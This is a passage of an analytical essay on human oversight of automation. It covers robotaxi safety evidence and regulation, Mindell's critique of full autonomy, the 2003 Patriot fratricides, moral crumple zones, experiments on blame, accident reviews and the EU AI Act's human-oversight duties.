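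Waymo's evidence is much better than what Tesla has offered for supervised driving. Waymo compares its cars with drivers in the same places and publishes its crash descriptions unredacted. Its figures are also a better measure of the software, because nobody in the car can prevent a crash, and a remote agent who takes several seconds to reply can't either.

The evidence is weakest for deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had roughly 1.5 over the distance Waymo reported. With so few expected, a count of zero or three could easily be due to chance. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year, so the evidence should become clearer fairly soon.

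Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, raises a different objection in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He argues that if the school bus fault was new in autumn 2025, the millions of earlier miles had not predicted it, because the cars were running different software then. In its recall filing, Waymo had already traced the fault to a software release that most of its cars received that September. A good record therefore supports confidence in a new version only if the company tests that version thoroughly before installing it on thousands of cars at once.

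An average can also hide poor performance in particular situations. Koopman thinks, from a rough calculation, that Waymo's cars may have been ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the law around school buses. The estimate is very uncertain, and human drivers are not a high standard, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus in Austin were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with construction zones. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

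One reader replied to Koopman that cars that do worse in a few rare situations may still be worth having if they prevent many deaths overall. That is a good reason to allow robotaxis, but not to leave a known fault in service. Austin's school district had asked Waymo only to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to Koopman, although it could have agreed and kept nearly all of the safety benefit.

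### The rules in late 2026

No federal standard in the United States governs remote assistance. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they decide how many agents to employ, where to base them and how long a car may wait for an answer. Zoox is a partial exception, because NHTSA attached training and reporting conditions to the exemption that lets the company run its unconventional vehicles.

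States have filled some of the gaps. California requires training for remote staff. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. A 2025 Texas law requires driverless services to have a state authorisation, which officials can suspend. Germany went further with a 2021 law requiring a "technical supervisor" who can approve a driverless vehicle's proposed manoeuvres or switch it off.

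In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications and for communication delays, and to make companies report on their use of remote staff. He also asked NHTSA to investigate. A ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the error in Austin. The reporting requirement may be the most useful part of the bill, because regulators could use figures on the frequency of requests, response times and agents' error rates to judge whether the other limits were worth imposing.

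Koopman proposes that federal regulators test how the cars respond to school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but thinks a test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and make recalls easier to order. For school buses, the test should include the remote agents, because when a car asks for help, the result depends on what it does after receiving their answer.

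Existing vehicle standards assume a driver behind a steering wheel, but Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation as Tesla began to deploy about 1,000 Cybercabs in Austin in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had declared that the Cybercab met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla was right to treat some standards as not applicable. The agency began a similar review of Zoox in 2022 and closed it in 2025, when it granted Zoox's exemption.

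The investigation concerns how Tesla certified the car, not how well it drives. The missing controls also matter when a Cybercab gets stuck, because a police officer or firefighter can't get in and drive it out of the way, as they could with a robotaxi that has a steering wheel. They may have to wait for one of Tesla's remote staff to move it.

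## How researchers place autonomy in its social and institutional setting

Robotaxi companies took the driver out of the car and then hired people to advise it. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, thinks something similar happens with every machine that people call autonomous. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he rejected three beliefs as myths. The first, linear progress, is that machines develop from human control through remote control to autonomy. The second, replacement, is that a machine simply takes over a person's job, which resembles what other researchers call the substitution myth. The third, full autonomy, is that a machine can work entirely without people. Mindell argues that people are still involved, though they may sit in a distant control room or may have made their decisions months earlier while writing the software.

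### Moon landings and an undersea robot

The Apollo programme is his best-known evidence against linear progress. *Should cars be fully driverless* (Dizikes, 2015) reports that planners at first expected automatic flights with the astronauts as passengers. The crews ended up doing much of the critical work, partly because of what the astronauts told the planners. On all six landings, the commander took over from the automatic guidance near the surface. He tilted the craft with a hand controller and set its rate of descent with a switch, while the computer calculated how to fire the thrusters and the engine.

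Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automatic than Apollo. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that this was mainly because their analog technology was less advanced, whereas Apollo's digital computer let engineers include the astronauts more flexibly.

The astronauts' manual Moon landings are a good counterexample to linear progress, but they don't show that the astronauts landed better than a computer would have. NASA's Surveyor probes had already landed on the Moon automatically in five of seven attempts. Many of the astronauts were former test pilots, who had professional reasons to want to fly.

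Mindell's other main example comes from his own work. In 1988 he joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, which operated Jason, an undersea robot connected to a ship by a long cable. Jason had very little computing power. Even when it held a constant depth automatically, the control loop ran through a computer on the ship. In the control room, a pilot flew the robot, an engineer watched its systems and worked the winch, a navigator moved the ship, and a fourth person logged the data. Ten or twenty scientists, students and film-makers might sit behind them, discussing what they saw. Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, recalled that if someone bumped your chair, you could believe for a moment that the robot had hit a rock.

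Jason let far more people take part in a dive than a small submarine could carry, rather than replacing the scientist on board one for one. Engineers had expected fully automatic vehicles to come next. Mindell argues that such vehicles became less useful as communications improved, because even a slow link to people on the surface made a vehicle more effective.

This arrangement is more practical for an expedition than for a taxi company. The robot Jason needed a crew of at least four, while one Waymo agent serves dozens of cars. Jason also carried no passengers and faced no traffic, so its crew could stop and discuss what to do next.

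### A forecast about driverless cars

Mindell predicted in 2015 that Google's fully driverless model would not be the most successful, for technical and social reasons. He expected driverless cars in niches such as theme parks, campuses and military bases, but doubted that people would hand control of their driving to "a big, opaque corporation". He also asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. In 2019 he told MIT News that learning to build robust autonomy into safety-critical systems at scale might take most of the century.

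Waymo grew out of Google's project, and its record on serious crashes is now fairly strong evidence on Mindell's question about safety, although the evidence on deaths alone is still thin. Its cars drive among school buses and building sites on ordinary city streets, which are nothing like a theme park, and the public pays a very large corporation to ride in them. Mindell also said that Google's approach needed perfectly updated maps and software without glitches, but Waymo's service has grown despite recalls that show it has neither.

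He has been right about sales so far. Millions of Americans own cars with driver assistance, while Waymo's fleet numbers in the thousands. He was also right that driverless cars would depend on maps, roads and people. But his defenders should not count every robotaxi with a remote adviser as a success for the forecast, because if one employee in an office makes a car less than fully autonomous, no car service could ever prove him wrong. His forecast was about cars that drive without a human supervising them, and such cars work over much larger areas than he expected.

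Mindell urged designers to aim for a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, with people and machines collaborating flexibly. Tesla's Autopilot shows the danger of taking this too literally, because it splits the task between the driver and the computer but leaves the driver to watch, which people do badly.

### What developers do about the rest of the world

Erik Stayton, one of the critics of SAE International's levels, wrote his doctoral thesis under Mindell. For *Humanizing autonomy* (2020), he did fieldwork among the engineers and social scientists at a developer of robotic cars. Their shared problem was to make a car do the "right thing" among people who may disagree about what that is. He found that developers either try to make the robot behave in ways people accept or try to make the world safer for the robot, and he described four strategies:

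- mapping roads and annotating the maps in advance;
- trying to give the car sensors that perceive everything around it;
- having software make the decisions;
- having people supervise the car as it operates.

The social scientists questioned all four and added another, in which the car communicates with people outside it, for example through lights or a display.

San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 shows how these strategies can combine at one junction. A car's map can mark a traffic light there. The car's sensors detect that the light is dark, its software classifies the junction as a four-way stop, and a remote agent may have to confirm this. An external display might then show other drivers that the car is about to go.

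Each strategy also gives work to different people. Surveyors and city staff must provide good maps and clear road markings before the journey, while company employees must supervise during it. Pedestrians must learn a new signal if the car uses a display, and nobody can train them all. Stayton's thesis helps explain why developers choose different strategies, but fieldwork at one company cannot establish which strategy prevents the most crashes.

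### Missy Cummings and the case for outside tests

Missy Cummings, who compared robotaxis with military drones, wants institutions to check such choices before the public has to live with them. She flew for the US Navy for nine years, first in the A-4, where she moved the control surfaces directly, and later in the F-18, where a computer interpreted her stick movements. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that during her three years on F-18s, one person died a month on average, always because of problems between human and machine. She left to take a doctorate in systems engineering, ran laboratories at MIT and Duke University, and now directs a centre for autonomy and robotics at George Mason University.

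In March 2016 Cummings told a Senate committee that driverless cars were not ready for widespread use, and that developers needed to move from demonstrations to systematic tests. At the same hearing, Google asked Congress to give regulators a quicker way to approve cars without conventional controls. The two positions were compatible in principle, since a quicker approval process could still require demanding tests.

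In recent research, Cummings's team drove several new car models towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph about 200 times and found that one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect a pedestrian. In another experiment, people drove a simulator for four hours while researchers measured their brain activity, which dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving themselves. Cummings concludes that a car that needs its driver to step in must be able to detect whether the driver can do so in time. She also wants companies to work out in advance how much information and how many tasks a remote operator can handle.

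Large language models can give different answers to the same question, and she thinks nobody should put them in charge of weapons or nuclear reactors.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made Cummings a senior adviser on safety in 2021, and she stayed for about a year. Elon Musk responded by calling her record biased against Tesla, and supporters of the company petitioned against her, pointing out that she sat on the board of Veoneer, which made sensors for cars. An official should disclose and give up such a tie, but it doesn't affect whether a car can detect a pedestrian, and Tesla could have answered her better with test results.

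Waymo has answered one common criticism by telling Congress that its agents advise the cars and do not drive them. Cummings still told Physics Today that remote operators are "babysitting" all of today's self-driving cars. This is an exaggeration for Waymo, whose agents look at a car only when it sends a request. But her example of the cars that stalled in San Francisco supports her point, because those cars were waiting for people.

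Demanding tests can also delay driverless cars, and if those cars prevent serious injuries, every month of delay allows some to happen. This is an argument for short, well-chosen tests of known dangers, such as the school bus test that Phil Koopman proposes, and against trying to prove a car safe in every situation before it can carry anyone.

### Patriot: an army that trusted its machine

Institutions can also misuse a machine whose limits they know. The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced the system's 2003 attacks on friendly aircraft to how the Army came to use automatic mode.

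The rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and radar tracks are easier to misidentify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each step, so crews switched the system to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The war left the Army very confident in the system. Hawley reviewed the research on automation in 1992 and warned that the Army was heading for trouble, but he persuaded nobody. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Their training stressed rote drills, and they learned to trust the system without question.

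During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and shot it down. Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then radar interference created a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile searched with its seeker for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18. The two shootings killed three airmen.

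The commanders had added a human decision, but it did not work as a safeguard because the same order both prepared the launchers and allowed them to fire. The director's mistake was mode confusion of the kind seen in airliners, except that the mode he misjudged was set at a different site.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew how the event ended and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. When Hawley gave his 1992 paper to the officer who had led the inquiry, one of the investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything.

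Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. He borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for the region between manual control and reliable full automation, which is roughly where Mindell would put the perfect five. Hawley and Mindell disagree less than they seem to, because sharing work with a machine suits people who already have something to do and some time to think. Jason's crew were busy throughout a dive and had time to talk. The general who requested Hawley's review described a Patriot crew's work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

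After 2003 the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its identifications. But by Hawley's account, it did not lengthen training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In later tests, similar errors occurred when events departed from the script. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases and learn from experience when to trust the system. He also wants the Army to test designs with operators early enough to change them.

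Hawley's account is limited as evidence because he is judging the importance of his own warning. He says his field can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often, which makes such warnings easy for a busy organisation to put off. The Army also could not simply have given up the automatic mode, which Hawley considers necessary against a mass missile attack. But these points do not excuse the Army for cutting training while it relied more on automation.

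### The moral crumple zone

The board's wish to reprimand the tactical director fits a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The idea grew out of a study of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots that she did with Tim Hwang. They found that courts kept holding pilots responsible even as automatic systems took over more of the flying, as she explained in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016). American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although control has spread to designers, managers and software. An autopilot also counts as working correctly if it disconnects in the way its certification allows,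 so if the aircraft then crashes, officially only the pilot can have failed.

Much of Elish's evidence comes from news coverage. Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. An Associated Press story about the regulator's findings mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Reports on Air France 447 likewise began with the pilots' confusion and mentioned much later that Airbus already knew about the icing of the speed probes. Elish accepts that the crew at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects to considering their actions separately from the conditions others had created.

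Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard about it. She infers that a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident becomes news immediately and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

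Her cases are well chosen, but she did not count how often the press or the courts blame operators. Later legal outcomes have been mixed. After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecuted only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. But in the case of Air France 447, which Elish called her clearest example, an appeal court held Airbus and Air France solely responsible in May 2026, 17 years after the crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her idea to Chernobyl and to AI companies, and argues that a "human in the loop" can shift liability from the provider to the user.

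### Blame for a crash the driver could hardly prevent

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested how the public assigns blame. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each person one of five stories. In every story, a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time met an unfamiliar situation and told the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed and the car crashed.

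The stories differed in what the driver had been doing. One driver had paid full attention. Two had chosen to use the entertainment system, one to find a podcast and the other to read the news for several minutes. The other two had let their minds wander, one to dinner and the other to holiday plans. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, then scored the responsibility of the driver, the car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100.

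In the researchers' statistical model, the car's score was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to take over, but these lower ratings did not reduce the driver's blame or shift any of it to the manufacturer. It also made no difference whether drivers had chosen their distraction or had daydreamed.

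Some of this blame is reasonable. People who make themselves unable to react, for instance by drinking, are still responsible for driving unsafely, and the same could apply to the driver reading the news. The results for the other drivers are more troubling. Nobody decides to daydream, and long spells of supervision encourage it. Even the driver who had paid full attention received far more blame than the company that designed the abrupt handover.

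The experiment also has weaknesses. Half the participants were 25 or younger, and most rarely or never drove a car with partial automation. The researchers did not tell them how hard it is to supervise a machine. In the published description, the long daydream lasts "a few seconds", just like the short one, so the comparison between long and short lapses is doubtful. Jurors who hear expert evidence may judge differently. In the Benavides case, a real jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, although the driver had reached for his phone.

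Other experiments are less consistent. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites two earlier studies of automated driving with conflicting results. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made a mistake, while in the other they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The results seem to depend on what is being compared. A person who had a chance to step in is likely to get most of the blame, as Elish would expect.

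### Comparing causes across many accidents

Two reviews looked across a range of accidents for what most often goes wrong, which headlines and experiments about blame don't show. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) was written at the Volpe Center, the US Transportation Department's research centre. Its abstract mentions 37 accidents, but its text and main table list 38. *Human-in-Loop Decision-Making and Autonomy* (Makri and colleagues, 2022) examines 26 reports on aircraft accidents to find lessons for other automated systems.

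| | Sheridan and Nadler | Makri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 38 failures, 20 of them involving aircraft | 26 aircraft accidents, 2016–2020 |
| How they chose them | Instructive examples, mostly from books and investigations | Began with 277 accidents, then kept recent ones with a detailed final report in English |
| Method | One author judged whether design, procedures, management or training had contributed | Sorted 722 passages from the reports into 15 factors |
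| Main result | All four causes were common, and 29 cases had more than one | Departures from standard procedures came up most, followed by poor handling of the situation |
| Role of design | Most failures came from simple things that designers or managers had overlooked | Aircraft design contributed to only three accidents |

Both reviews found that accidents seldom have a single cause. The Volpe review assigned all four causes only to Three Mile Island. Two or more people or organisations contributed to at least 22 of the 26 aviation accidents, and the most complicated accident involved eight people or organisations and 13 factors.

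The reviews seem to disagree about design because they examined different things. Sheridan and Nadler picked cases to illustrate bad design, including a confusing ballot paper and a video recorder's remote control. Makri and colleagues did not choose accidents because they involved automation, and one of theirs involved a Junkers Ju 52, an aircraft type from the 1930s. They also relied on what official investigators had written. An investigator can easily record that an action departed from a written procedure, but showing that a different display would have helped takes much more work. A count based on investigators' findings will therefore tend to understate the role of design.

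The category "departures from standard procedures" covers airlines, maintenance staff and regulators as well as pilots, so it does not mean only pilot error. Before one accident, for example, several serious incidents had gone unreported, so the authorities could not act on them.

The two reviews are useful for choosing remedies, but neither can show how common each cause is among all accidents with automated machines. Sheridan and Nadler ranked design that prevents errors first and training second. They thought warnings might help against lawsuits but were probably the least effective way to achieve safety. They also wanted air traffic control to end its "blame game", in which managers punish mistakes and controllers therefore avoid reporting them.

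### Laws that require human oversight

Some laws now require a person to oversee certain machines, but the Patriot missile system shows how little such a rule can achieve. For decades American law and military policy have demanded "positive human control" over automated air and missile defences. According to Hawley, nobody ever defined the phrase clearly, so officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

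Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

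The Act counts AI as high-risk in eight areas, including policing, employment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14 will therefore cover some software that helps keep an electricity grid safe. The article does not apply directly to cars or airliners, which have their own European safety laws. However, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adds to those laws.

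These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Parliament voted for a delay in June, and Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for the eight areas to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, when the law takes full effect, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The human oversight duty did not change. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only given itself more time.

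Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that such duties work. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies on software that helps officials decide matters such as who receives benefits or bail. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that research gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies ask. Officials often fail to spot the software's bad advice, and they also override good advice.

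In his view, the rules can then do harm. A government can answer critics of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and so keep using software it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. The official is also easy to blame for any error he or she misses.

Vehicle accidents support part of his argument. Arizona accepted the operator in Uber's test cars as a sufficient safeguard. Telling overseers about automation bias, as the AI Act requires, may not help much either. In Volvo's test-track experiment, drivers who had been told about the car's limits still hit the obstacle.

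The power to overrule a machine is also of little use if the machine controls the choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations. For some participants, an AI system narrowed the six possible responses to four, two or one. Someone with one option can approve it but cannot really decide anything. The paper recommends that designers give overseers the knowledge and influence they need to be responsible for an outcome.

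Ben Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that tests support the planned form of oversight. He wants the public then to be able to review and reject the plan. He does not propose simply removing the official, but his argument would go too far if it led governments to drop human review. An official deciding on a benefit claim usually has far more time than a driver, and can ask the claimant for a missing document. Someone wrongly refused also needs a person to appeal to.

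This would have been a good question to ask Uber in 2018. Article 14 would be stronger if it required such tests with the people who will oversee the system. The tests would still need a competent and independent reviewer. The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react.
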